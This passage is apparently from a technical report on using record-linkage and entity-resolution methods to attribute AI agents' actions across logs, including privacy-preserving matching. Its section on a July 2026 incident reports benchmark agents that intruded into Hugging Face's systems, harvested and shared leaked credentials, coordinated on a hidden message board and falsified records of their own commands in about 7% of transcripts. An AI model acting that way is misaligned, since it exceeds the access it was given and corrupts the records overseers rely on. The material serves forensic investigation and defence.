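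Shared causes can also lead to missed matches. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) points out that a single event may make several fields disagree in a true match. If an agent moves to another cloud region between two visits, its network range, time zone and client string might all change, and the model would penalise the true match three times for one move.

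Dependence also makes the estimates of m and u less reliable. EM picks out pairs that agree on many fields at once, so if thousands of unrelated sessions come from one popular set-up, it may wrongly classify them as sessions from the same agent.

Researchers disagree more about how much harm dependence does than about whether it exists. Fellegi and Sunter warned that it could make the weights meaningless as probabilities, but they believed linkage to be "quite robust" if the files contained enough identifying information. *CVPL* (2026), which studies the privacy risks of releasing data, shows how inaccurate linkage can be without it. On data that publishers had altered for privacy while preserving correlations between fields, the standard model linked 93% of records, but only 13% of its links were correct.

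Both can be right. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* describes an experiment in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were weak and made little difference when they were strong. The routine fields in agent logs are mostly weak, so dependence should matter a lot unless the logs also share something like the rare delivery note.

The simplest remedy is to combine correlated fields. The vendor can count how often a random session shares the whole combination of network range, screen size and time zone, instead of multiplying separate u values for each field.

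An alternative is to keep the fields separate and add a term for their interaction. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, fitted the independent model to a health department's patient register and compared the correlations it predicted with those in the data, where the link between telephone number and zip code stood out. When they added this link to the model, the number of declared matches fell from 1,152 to 1,082. Nobody checked the disputed pairs by hand, so the study shows that allowing for dependence changes the number of matches, but not how much it improves accuracy.

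Neither remedy adds information that is missing from the logs. In one set of Schnell and Weiand's simulations, linking on name, birth date and sex found 96.2% of true matches on average. Adding place of birth raised this to 99.1%, and further adding birth name, country of birth and a precise location raised it only to 99.3%. At the scale of a country, even a small shortfall means many missed matches. They expect 500,000 to 1,000,000 when linking a large register without a shared ID number under optimistic conditions.

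Other research relaxes the assumption that each field has one fixed m. *FlexRL* (Robach, van de Wiel and Hof, 2026) presents software that treats a value as more likely to have changed the longer the time between two records. In a small simulation with one changeable field, this raised the share of true links found from 44% to 57%, while the share of false links stayed at 18%. Client strings would suit this approach because they change with every software update. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* instead lets error rates differ between groups of people and between organisations, which reduced bias in its simulations. A shop with an unreliable clock could similarly have its own m for the time field.

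### Checking for false matches

The easiest check uses the model's own probabilities. If the links have an average probability of 98%, about 2% of them should be false. But if the model counts the same evidence twice, its probabilities will be too high, and the check will underestimate the share of false links.

*False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) proposes adding made-up records to one of the files. These resemble real records but belong to nobody, so any link to one of them is false. Suppose a vendor adds 100,000 made-up sessions to its million real ones, and the program links three of them to orders. There are ten times as many real sessions, so about 30 of the links to those are probably false too.

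The FlexRL team compared both checks on two rounds of an Italian household survey for which the true links are known. At the threshold they chose, the program made 282 links. The share of false links was 2% when estimated from the program's own probabilities and 10% when estimated from the synthetic records, but the true share was 16%. The team had already merged two closely related employment fields, but the combined field was still associated with sex, which violates the independence assumption. The synthetic check did better because it doesn't rely on that assumption, though its estimate was still too low by more than a third. Its accuracy depends on how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones. For agents, the synthetic records would have to reproduce clusters of near-identical sessions, where many false matches would arise.

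Exact agreement can be weak evidence of a match. In the same survey, when the team linked every pair that agreed on all the fields, 83% of the links were false.

Linkage errors also carry over into later uses of the linked records. In simulations in *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025), a conventional two-stage analysis produced uncertainty intervals that contained the true value as little as 2.8% of the time. Intervals from models that included the uncertainty about links contained it 81% to 84% of the time. A vendor that stores "order linked to session" without the probability would risk the same overconfidence.

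The errors may not be random either. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) addresses cases where the fields used for linking overlap with or depend on the explanatory variables in the later analysis. Ignoring this can bias the estimates considerably. If careful abusers leave fewer linkable traces than careless ones, a study of linked incidents will mostly describe careless abusers.

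### When someone falsifies the fields

The Fellegi–Sunter model treats wrong values as accidents, such as typing mistakes. *CVPL* notes that the designers of classical linkage methods usually had cooperative data integration in mind, not an adversary. A deployer who wants to avoid a link, or to direct suspicion at someone else, supplies wrong values deliberately, so m and u estimated from honest traffic no longer apply.

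If a deployer alters fields to avoid recognition, the true value of m is lower than the estimate. Each disagreement then counts too heavily against the right match, so the model is more likely to miss it.

A u of 0.00001 means that a string seldom recurs by accident, but u doesn't measure how easily someone could copy the string. The rare strings that add the most weight are therefore also the most useful for an imitator to copy.

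Suppose that, before comparing any logs, an investigator thinks Ana's agent is 20 times more likely than an imitator to have placed the order. A perfect imitator would match on every field as often as Ana's agent does, so comparing the logs leaves the odds at 20 to 1. The probability that Ana's agent was responsible therefore cannot exceed about 95%, even if the combined match weights imply 99.98%. Comparing more fields of the same kind won't raise that limit. The investigator needs evidence that an imitator could not easily reproduce, such as a signature made with a secret key.

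## Joining many logs into one agent's history

A match weight compares two records, which suits a single disputed order. But an investigator often wants to know everything an agent did: the order for forty motors, the email about the price, the pages it read at two other shops and the vendor session behind them. Assembling this history is a problem of *entity resolution*, which means grouping records from any number of files into clusters, so that each cluster contains all the records of one real entity and no others. The usual procedure is to clean the records, choose which pairs to compare, score those pairs, group the records into clusters and measure the errors.

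### Choosing which pairs to compare

One click can leave dozens of lines in a log, because a browser requests a page's images and scripts separately. A program may also resend a request that gets no answer. The investigator combines the lines from each action into one record, converts all times to one time zone and puts client strings into one format. Too much cleaning can make matching less reliable. For example, deleting version numbers from client strings makes records from the same agent agree more often, but it also makes records from different agents agree more often, which may lower the field's match weight.

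Two logs of 1,000,000 records each make 10^12 pairs. At a million comparisons a second, scoring them all would take more than eleven days. *Blocking* avoids this by scoring only the pairs that pass a quick test. Suppose the investigator divides one day into ten-second blocks and compares two records only if they fall in the same block. There are 8,640 blocks, so if traffic is even, the number of pairs drops by that factor to about 116 million, which take about two minutes to score.

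Agent traffic may be very uneven. If many deployers start their agents on the hour, a single block could hold 50,000 records from each log. That block would produce 2.5 billion pairs, more than twenty times the total for a whole day of evenly spread traffic.

Blocking also loses true matches. With ten-second blocks, a reply that the vendor logs at 12:00:09 and the resulting order that the shop logs at 12:00:11 fall in different blocks, so the pair is never scored, however well the other fields agree. Blocks of this length separate 20% of true pairs whose times differ by two seconds, half of those that differ by five, and all of those that differ by ten or more.

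A sliding window compares each record with those up to five seconds before or after it. This produces about as many pairs as the fixed blocks, but it keeps every true pair whose records are within five seconds of each other, including those that a block boundary would split. If the shop's clock is thirty seconds fast, though, both methods will miss nearly every true pair. The investigator therefore needs to measure the difference between the clocks first, using events known to appear in both logs, such as a test order.

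Most projects block more than once. A second pass might compare all records that share an order number or a rare phrase, whatever the time of day, and any pair that either pass finds goes on to scoring. This helps most when the passes fail for different reasons. For example, a wrong clock can make a time-based pass miss a pair that a pass based on order numbers still finds.

### How one bad link merges two agents

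Pair scoring produces a list of links, and the simplest way to turn them into histories is to put all records that connect, directly or through other records, into one cluster. This rule, known as *connected components*, assumes that if A and B come from the same agent, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. But each link is only probable, so the rule can combine records from different agents. For example, a visit from Ana's office network might match her order on one set of fields and a scraper's request on another. Ana's agent and the scraper would then share a cluster, even though the order and the scraper's request have nothing in common.

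The risk grows quickly with the length of the histories. Two agents with 100 actions each have 10,000 cross pairs. If the program falsely matches one unrelated pair in 10,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad link is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and one bad link is enough to merge the two agents. With ten such agents, the chance that all ten end up in a single cluster exceeds 99%. Bringing the risk for two agents down to 1% would take a false-match rate of about one in a million.

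Agents' fields often agree for shared reasons, so these errors probably aren't independent. The 63% figure is too high for agents with very different setups and too low for agents with similar ones.

Other clustering rules require more than one link. The table compares how they treat two invented cases. In the first, a single false link connects two unrelated agents with 100 actions each. In the second, one agent moved to a new cloud provider after its first 100 actions, and only 30 of the 10,000 pairs of actions that span the move still look like matches.

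| Rule | Joins two groups if | Two strangers, 1 link | One agent that moved, 30 links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected components | Any cross pair links | Merges them wrongly | Keeps it whole |
| Complete linkage | Every cross pair links | Keeps them apart | Splits it |
| Average linkage | The average score of the cross pairs is high enough | Keeps them apart | Splits it |
| Correlation clustering | Joining overrides fewer pair decisions than separating | Keeps them apart | Splits it |

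Correlation clustering looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest pair decisions. If two unrelated agents' records have one link and 9,999 non-links between them, keeping the two sets separate contradicts only the link, while merging them contradicts all 9,999 non-links. Finding the best grouping takes too long for large files, so programs approximate it.

Complete linkage is too strict for most purposes. If the program misses 5% of true matches, the two five-action halves of a ten-action history will have all 25 links between them only 28% of the time. Average linkage and correlation clustering can join the halves despite some missing links, but like complete linkage, they split the history of the agent that moved. To keep that history together, the investigator needs either evidence that stays the same after a move, such as the vendor account, or a scoring model that allows for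 changes in network fields over time.

None of these rules can separate the wholesaler's fifty identical copies, because nearly every pair drawn from different copies looks like a match. Information from outside the scores can help. Each order comes from only one session, so the investigator can forbid any cluster that assigns an order to two sessions.

### Scoring a clustering

Plain accuracy is a useless measure here. If a million of the 10^12 pairs are true matches, a program that links nothing at all is right 99.9999% of the time. Researchers use precision and recall instead, and they can calculate both for pairs or for whole clusters:

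- *Pairwise precision* is the share of the pairs in the program's clusters that really belong together.
- *Pairwise recall* is the share of the pairs that really belong together that the program puts in the same cluster.
- *Cluster precision* is the share of the program's clusters that contain one agent's complete history and nothing else.
- *Cluster recall* is the share of real agents whose complete history appears as a cluster of its own.

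The measures can give very different results. For example, two programs might each group the actions of 100 agents that took 100 actions each. One program merges two of the agents and gets the rest right. The other keeps all the agents apart but puts one action from each history in a cluster by itself.

| Measure | Merges two agents | Drops one action from each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise precision | 98% | 100% |
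| Pairwise recall | 100% | 98% |
| Cluster precision | 99% | 0% |
| Cluster recall | 98% | 0% |

The program that drops actions fails completely on the cluster measures. A vendor deciding whom to suspend would still prefer it, because the other program attributes the actions of one deployer's agent to another deployer. The cluster measures suit an investigator who needs the full history, for instance to find the one page that contained a hidden instruction.

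Pairwise measures have a different bias, toward agents with long histories. An agent with 1,000 actions contributes about as many pairs as 100 agents with 100 actions each, so a program can score well overall by handling the long histories correctly, even if it fails on short-lived agents. A study of helpers that run for four seconds should report results for them separately.

All four measures require records whose correct matches are known. Researchers who link records about people can often check their results against an ID number, or have clerks review a sample. There seems to be no public collection of agent logs from several companies with the true instance marked on each entry. Companies treat such logs as confidential, and a clerk at one company can't label a history that is partly in another company's files. Labelled records from test agents would be only a partial substitute.

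Without such data, outsiders have to rely heavily on real incidents to learn about joining agent logs. The best documented one took place in July 2026.

### The two investigations of July 2026

Agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark got into Hugging Face's production systems. Attribution was easier than in most cases because OpenAI was both the model vendor and the deployer, so nobody had to trace a customer account or disposable email address to a legal person. Even so, the two companies didn't realise they were investigating the same agents until a week after the last action that Hugging Face recorded.

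Hugging Face had two sources of evidence. Its own platform logs covered its programming interface and the machines that process datasets. During its response, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from a third-party sandbox, a hosted environment for running code, which the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of the technical timeline that Hugging Face later published. Investigators used the sandbox logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters. They mapped the actions to shell commands, correlated them with the platform logs, and deciphered most of the encrypted material using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

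The clusters average fewer than three actions each, so each one is probably closer to a single step in the intrusion than to the history of an individual agent.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an autonomous agent system that had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. The company used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and worked out a timeline and a list of affected credentials in hours instead of days. But it did not know which model the agents were using, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. If it was an open-weight model, there might have been no vendor log to find.

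OpenAI contacted Hugging Face almost immediately, but only as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual calls on the company's internal systems. Responders traced them to a run of the hacking benchmark. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face, and the flagged activity was not part of that intrusion.

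OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence on 20 July. Agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI refers to only as Organization 1. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had shown that an intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence.

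Two unrelated investigations are very unlikely to find the same long random credential by chance. However, the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. OpenAI accordingly writes that the shared credentials made a single incident "possible", and that the server name and the account gave further support. The account is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI had found the credentials in that same account. The server name is stronger evidence because it pointed directly to OpenAI. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the name or whether it recognised whose server it was.

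The companies made the link because one called the other about a narrower problem. OpenAI might have made it sooner by searching its records for its own server's name or the Organization 1 account, but Hugging Face's public post included neither.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those involved. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out on 29 July that other models might have been involved, and that outsiders still didn't know when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave that date as 20 July. The technical report published with it names only two models and attributes most of the work to the unreleased one.

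### When many agents share a credential

Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's did not show which agent had done what. By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for an internal server that supplied software packages. A log entry under that credential showed that one of those workloads had made a request, but not which one.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion began, so the credential does not explain why the intrusion was hard to trace. Removing it did not give each agent its own identity, and agents on the rebuilt server left messages for one another without logging in.

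Hugging Face's tokens posed a similar problem. On 10 July, an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could get them. Agents later shared a credential from Hugging Face's production systems in the same way. A request made with a leaked user token appears in the log under its owner's name, but the sender could be that user, any of hundreds of agents, or a stranger who found the same leak.

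Using connected components to link records by leaked token would wrongly merge all the agents that used the token, along with its innocent owner. If some of those agents also used a second token, everyone who used the second token would join the cluster. But ignoring the tokens would lose good evidence for separating OpenAI's agents from Hugging Face's ordinary visitors. It makes more sense to use a leaked token as evidence that a request belongs to the intrusion, and to give it no weight in deciding which agent sent the request.

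A shared secret can also make agents that never ran together look like one agent. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found and used key material that earlier agents had left on a server. A program that treated possession of the key as proof of identity would have combined separate runs on different models into one history.

Network addresses were little help either, because the agents sent their requests from the third-party sandbox. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in the singular, although OpenAI's records show that there were hundreds.

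### Tracing messages to individual agents

That count comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with records that Hugging Face never had: about 1,300 transcripts, each showing the actions and reasoning of one agent run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on the package server. They found that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

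Tracing a message to its author worked well with full transcripts. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, and the author but not the action in six more. Most of those gaps arose because a transcript ended too early or lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset. One agent also found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

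This test mainly measures recall. A case would have counted as a success even if the search returned the wrong author, although such an error is unlikely when a transcript contains the command that wrote the message. The test covers messages, not the actions in Hugging Face's logs. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of what happened there.

An earlier attempt had gone much worse. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. When the investigators sampled messages about the attack, most came from agents outside this set, and a larger check by OpenAI put the set's coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI then searched for all transcripts from the benchmark that mentioned the message board's location and found 1,196. The search used to select transcripts was in effect a blocking rule, because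 the investigators could not match a message to an agent whose transcript the search had missed, however carefully they made the comparison.

The timing of actions was also uncertain, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a date command, and estimated the other times by interpolation. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Stretches with many known times were overrepresented in the test, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

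With an error of that size, ten-second blocks would separate more than half of the true pairs, even if the other log's clock were perfect. A window of five minutes on either side would keep nearly all of them, but for two logs of a million records each over one day, it would produce about 7 billion pairs, 60 times as many as the blocks.

The agents also chose names for themselves, which were usually reliable, though Wijk and colleagues weren't sure of that until they had the larger set of transcripts and could trace almost any message to its author. The names could still mislead. The agent that started the message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and a second agent with the same task also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

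On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of the day. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but nothing on the board proved who that was.

Even the transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, because agents had deliberately falsified the record of at least one command in about 7% of them. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

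Because most transcripts were extremely long, the investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

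## Comparing logs without revealing them

The outside investigators at OpenAI could trace messages to agents because the company let them read its transcripts. The shop that received Ana's order for forty motors can't read the vendor's log, which contains other customers' contracts and medical questions. The shop's own log contains purchases by people uninvolved in the dispute.

*Privacy-preserving record linkage* methods find the records two files have in common without either side sharing the rest. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from health researchers and statistical agencies, who use them for records about people.

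### Keyed hashes

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, and running the function backwards is impractical. But anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match, so companies use a *keyed* hash, which also depends on a secret.

The shop and the vendor agree on a key, use it to hash the fields they want to compare, and send the hashes to a third party with a record number for each. The third party looks for equal hashes and reports the matching record numbers. It learns the size of each file, which records match and how often each value recurs, but not the values themselves. The companies shouldn't swap hashes directly, because each knows the key and could test guesses against the other's file. The method takes very little computing power.

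The drawback of hashing is that similar identifiers, such as "shop-agent/2.1" and "shop-agent/2.2", have unrelated hashes. Japan's national database of health insurance claims has this problem with names. It gives each person two hashes, one of which combines name, birth date and sex. *Linkage Rate Between Data From Health Checks and Health Insurance Claims* explains that a typing error, or a space between the family name and first name, produces a completely different hash. *Secure Privacy Preserving Record Linkage of Large Databases* (Schnell and Borgs, 2017) reports error rates of up to 20% per identifier in practice. Combining fields makes this worse. If three fields each disagree in 10% of true pairs, independently, a single hash of all three misses 27% of the pairs.

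### Bloom filters for values that nearly agree

Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2009), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters*, proposed an encoding that keeps similar strings similar. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. The method works as follows:

1. The two companies agree on the length of the filter, a number of hash functions and a secret key.
2. Each company splits every string into overlapping pairs of characters.
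3. The hash functions turn each pair into several positions in the filter, and the company sets the bits there to 1.
4. Both companies send their filters to a third party, with a random number for each record.
5. The third party compares the filters and reports which record numbers match best.

The string "shop-agent/2.1" has 13 pairs, from "sh" and "ho" to "2." and ".1". The string "shop-agent/2.2" has the same pairs except that it ends in ".2", so the two share 12. The *Dice similarity* is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in both sets:

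2 × 12 / (13 + 13) = 24/26 ≈ 0.92

The third party can't see the pairs, so it applies the same formula to the bits that are set to 1. With two hash functions and no overlaps, each filter has 26 such bits, 24 of them shared, and the similarity is still 48/52, or 0.92.

However, different pairs can map to the same bit. If one of the two bits for ".1" is also a bit for "sh", the first filter has only 25 bits set to 1, and the similarity rises to 48/51, or 0.94. If all the bits for ".1" and ".2" are also bits for shared pairs, the two filters are identical.

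Collisions usually raise the similarity, especially for strings that have little in common. With ten hash functions and 1,000 bits, the expected similarity is about 0.93 for the two client strings and about 0.12 for two 13-pair strings that share no pairs. With only 100 bits, these figures rise to 0.96 and 0.73, so unrelated strings begin to look like misspellings of each other. In a 30-bit example by Schnell and colleagues, the similarity of SMITH and SMYTH rises from 0.67 to 0.76.

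Comparing two filters takes very little computation, so the method scales to large files. The companies never see each other's filters, and the third party sees only bit patterns and their similarities. A similarity of 0.92 means only that the strings are alike. Two unrelated deployers could easily be running versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the same program, so the score still needs a match weight.

### How patterns give values away

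A secret key stops the third party from testing guesses, but a common value still produces a common pattern. Someone who knows roughly how often each value occurs can use those frequencies to work out what some patterns stand for. Schnell and colleagues identified this risk in 2009, and later researchers confirmed it. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) reports that attacks have correctly recovered some encoded values even in large real-world databases. *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, a project summary from Germany's main research funder, the DFG, reports that the method used by German cancer registries was more vulnerable to "almost trivial attacks" than earlier publications had suggested.

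One response is to put several fields into a single filter, so that the frequencies of any one field are harder to see. This makes matching somewhat less accurate, because the third party can no longer weight the fields separately. Another response is to mix the filter's bits, so that an output bit no longer corresponds to one position in the original filter. Armknecht, Heng and Schnell (2023) added such a step in *Strengthening Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage using Diffusion*. Armknecht and Schäfer (2026), in *Breaking BAD?*, broke Bloom filters with added diffusion and proposed a replacement.

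Designers can also flip some bits at random, which lets them state a mathematical privacy guarantee. But one person's record sets many bits, so a guarantee for each bit is weaker than a guarantee for the person. The subtitle of *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage* (Ziyad, Christen and colleagues, 2026), "Protecting the bits but not the people", summarizes this objection.

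Given this history, publishing encoded logs or sending them to a stranger seems unwise, even with a new encoding. Organisations that use Bloom filters generally also rely on contracts and secure premises.

### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* lets two companies find the values they have in common without a third party. *Fuzzy Private Set Union via Oblivious Key Homomorphic Encryption Retrieval* (2026) describes the general promise that the inputs stay private, apart from what anyone can deduce from the output.

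One classic version uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but undoing it is impractical. Suppose the shop has a secret a, the vendor has a secret b, and H(x) is the hash of a value x, expressed as a number:

1. The shop sends H(x)^a for each of its values.
2. The vendor raises each of these to the power b and returns the results in the same order.
3. The vendor also sends H(y)^b for each of its own values, in random order.
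4. The shop raises these to the power a and looks for results that appear in both lists.

If x and y are equal, both calculations give H(x)^(ab). If they differ, the shop sees two unrelated numbers. The shop learns which of its values the vendor also has, and how many values the vendor submitted. The vendor learns only the size of the shop's list, unless the shop tells it the result.

If each company has a million values, each performs two million of these operations. At a tenth of a millisecond per operation, this takes each company a little over three minutes on one processor core. At 32 bytes per number, the companies exchange about 96 megabytes.

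This version requires exact equality, so it tolerates errors no better than keyed hashing. *Fuzzy* private set intersection also matches values that are close enough. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents a protocol that matches two points if no coordinate differs by more than a fixed amount, which would suit timestamps. Its security proof relies on one party's points being far enough apart, which could be a problem for logs in which thousands of agents start on the hour.

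No version can check that the inputs are genuine. A shop could learn when the vendor's customers were active by submitting every second of the day as an order time. The companies therefore need to limit the size of the lists or require proof that the entries are genuine.

### Secure multiparty computation

*Secure multiparty computation* goes further. It can calculate almost any function of the two files, including a full match weight, and reveal only the result. A common approach splits each value into random-looking shares.

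Suppose the vendor logs a reply at 12:00:09 and the shop logs an order at 12:00:11. In seconds since midnight, these are 43,209 and 43,211. The companies use two servers that don't share information with each other, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100,000.

| | Server 1 receives | Server 2 receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's time, 43,209 | 70,000 | 73,209 |
| Shop's time, 43,211 | 15,000 | 28,211 |
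| Shop minus vendor | 45,000 | 55,002 |

Each company picks one share at random and chooses the other so that the two add up to the true time. Neither server can learn anything from its own column. The numbers in the bottom row add up to 100,002, which wraps around to 2, the gap in seconds. The servers can exchange further masked messages to find out whether the gap is under five seconds without revealing that it is 2.

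The same technique can compare Bloom filters while they remain split into shares. *Mainzelliste SecureEpiLinker (MainSEL)* describes software that links medical records this way. No single party sees a whole filter, so nobody can count the patterns, and the comparison still tolerates spelling errors.

Comparing logs this way takes a lot of computation and communication. If each comparison took one kilobyte of messages, comparing all 10^12 pairs from two logs of a million records would take a petabyte. Comparing only records in the same ten-second block would cut that to about 116 gigabytes, but would reveal to the servers how many records fall in each block. Comparing one disputed order against a million sessions would take only one gigabyte, so these demands are much less of an obstacle for single incidents. Christen and colleagues report that most real applications choose less demanding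 encodings such as Bloom filters, even though they lack formal guarantees.

### A trusted linkage unit

The oldest solution is to have an organisation that both sides trust do the matching. Christen and colleagues call this organisation a *linkage unit*. Usually, each company sends it only record numbers and the fields needed for matching. The unit finds the matches and gives each pair a new number. The companies then attach that number to the details they want to share, such as the order or the account, and send those to a separate organisation that merges them.

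No single organisation sees both the identifying fields and the merged details. The unit handles errors as well as any other linkage method, because it can work with plain values and have a person review doubtful pairs. The companies still learn which of their own records matched. Another design avoids this by sending the matches straight to the merging organisation, but then each company must send it the details of every record, including those that didn't match. That would disclose too much for a vendor with a million sessions and one disputed order.

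Linking the files takes little computation but may require a lot of legal work. NORC's *PPRL2-23-N02* (2026) describes a project that linked two files within the same US science agency and still needed a formal data-sharing agreement, restricted premises and a security review of the software. The linkage unit's employees may also be careless or curious. Encoding the fields before sending them reduces that risk, which is why many projects combine a linkage unit with hashes or Bloom filters.

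### How much accuracy encoding costs

The clearest test compares encoded and plain versions of the same records. In *A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters*, Randall, Wichmann and colleagues (2022) linked 68,955 Western Australian death records to about 5.6 million hospital records. One team linked records encoded as Bloom filters, without seeing the names or the correct matches, while another linked the plain records. For 99.3% of the death records, the two teams found exactly the same hospital records.

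The plain linkage found extra hospital records for 432 deaths, and these were correct in 383 cases. In 291 of the 432 cases, the encoded linkage missed the records because the teams had accidentally set up their blocking rules differently, not because of the encoding. Both teams used strict rules, which Randall and colleagues note may have made the task easier.

Exact hashes can also work well if each record has several. In 2022, Mirel, Resnick and colleagues, in *A methodological assessment of privacy preserving record linkage*, matched about 4.2 million US hospital patients to death records using *tokens*, each a hash of several fields combined. Two records needed to share only one token to match. Measured against an earlier linkage of the unhashed data, precision was 93.8% and recall 98.7%. Many errors came from tokens built on part of a name, sex and birth date. Dropping the token combinations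 that were wrong more than half the time raised precision to 98.9% and lowered recall to 97.8%. But the team used the earlier linkage's results to decide which combinations to drop, and anyone without such results would have to guess. The best tokens included a Social Security number, for which agent logs have no general equivalent.

The threshold can matter more than the encoding. In *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) studied 849,157 patients at two neighbouring Los Angeles hospital systems. A commercial program scored pairs of records by their tokens, and reviewers checked samples of the matches by hand.

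| Matching method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens, strict threshold | 100% | 30.6% |
| Tokens, middle threshold | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| Tokens, permissive threshold | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| Plain identifiers, existing hospital software | 99.6% | 61.5% |

The tokens did better than plain identifiers partly because the tokens used Social Security numbers and the hospital software didn't. The recall figures are probably also too high, because they leave out patients whom both systems missed.

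Encoding also makes mistakes harder to notice. NORC, a research organisation, used Bloom filters to link US doctorate holders to research grants. It planned to include the last four digits of Social Security numbers, but comparing results with and without them suggested a fault in one file. After several failed attempts to find the cause, the project dropped the digits.

NORC didn't know which links were correct, so it estimated accuracy using sex, a field it had left out of the matching. Records of different people agree on sex about half the time, while records of the same person nearly always do. If 96% of the links agree, about 92% are probably correct. NORC's final estimates were 92.5% precision and 91.5% recall. Companies linking agent logs could hold back a field in the same way, as long as the matching fields didn't already determine it.

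### Which parts of an agent log can stay private

Private matching works best on values that nobody could guess. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible value at a million guesses a second.

| Value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on a known day, to the second | 86,400 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Six-digit order number | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| Internet address of the older, four-number kind | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
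| Random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

A random token that appears in both logs is well suited to keyed hashing or private set intersection, because it has no spelling variants and is practically impossible to guess. Times, addresses and client strings are easier to guess, so hashing them offers little protection from anyone who has the key. Bloom filters don't solve this. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey, describes their weaknesses as most acute where there are few likely values and an attacker has background knowledge. For example, if a fifth of all sessions send the same client string, its pattern in the filters will be easy to recognise.

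Times also need a different encoding. "11:59:59" and "12:00:01" are two seconds apart but share no pairs of characters, while "12:00:01" and "21:00:01" are nine hours apart and have a similarity of 0.67. It is better to fill the filter with every second within five seconds of the event. Two events two seconds apart then share 9 of their 11 entries, for a similarity of 0.82.

Free text is even harder to compare. The unusual delivery note was the strongest evidence in Ana's case, but it appears somewhere inside a long session. The vendor could hash every run of eight words in each session and compare the hashes with those from the note. A session of 10,000 words contains 9,993 such runs, so a million sessions of that length would produce about ten billion hashes.

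In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used private set intersection to learn that they had found the same stolen credentials, without either showing the other its full list. But Hugging Face didn't know whose model was involved, so it would have had to run the protocol with one vendor after another.

Even a perfectly private method reveals its result. If two shops compare their logs, each learns from a match that Ana's agent visited the other. Christen and colleagues point out that businesses have a commercial interest in this kind of information about their customers. If a shop submits a single order to a vendor, a yes or no answer reveals whether that customer's agent uses the vendor, and reporting only the number of matches reveals the same thing.

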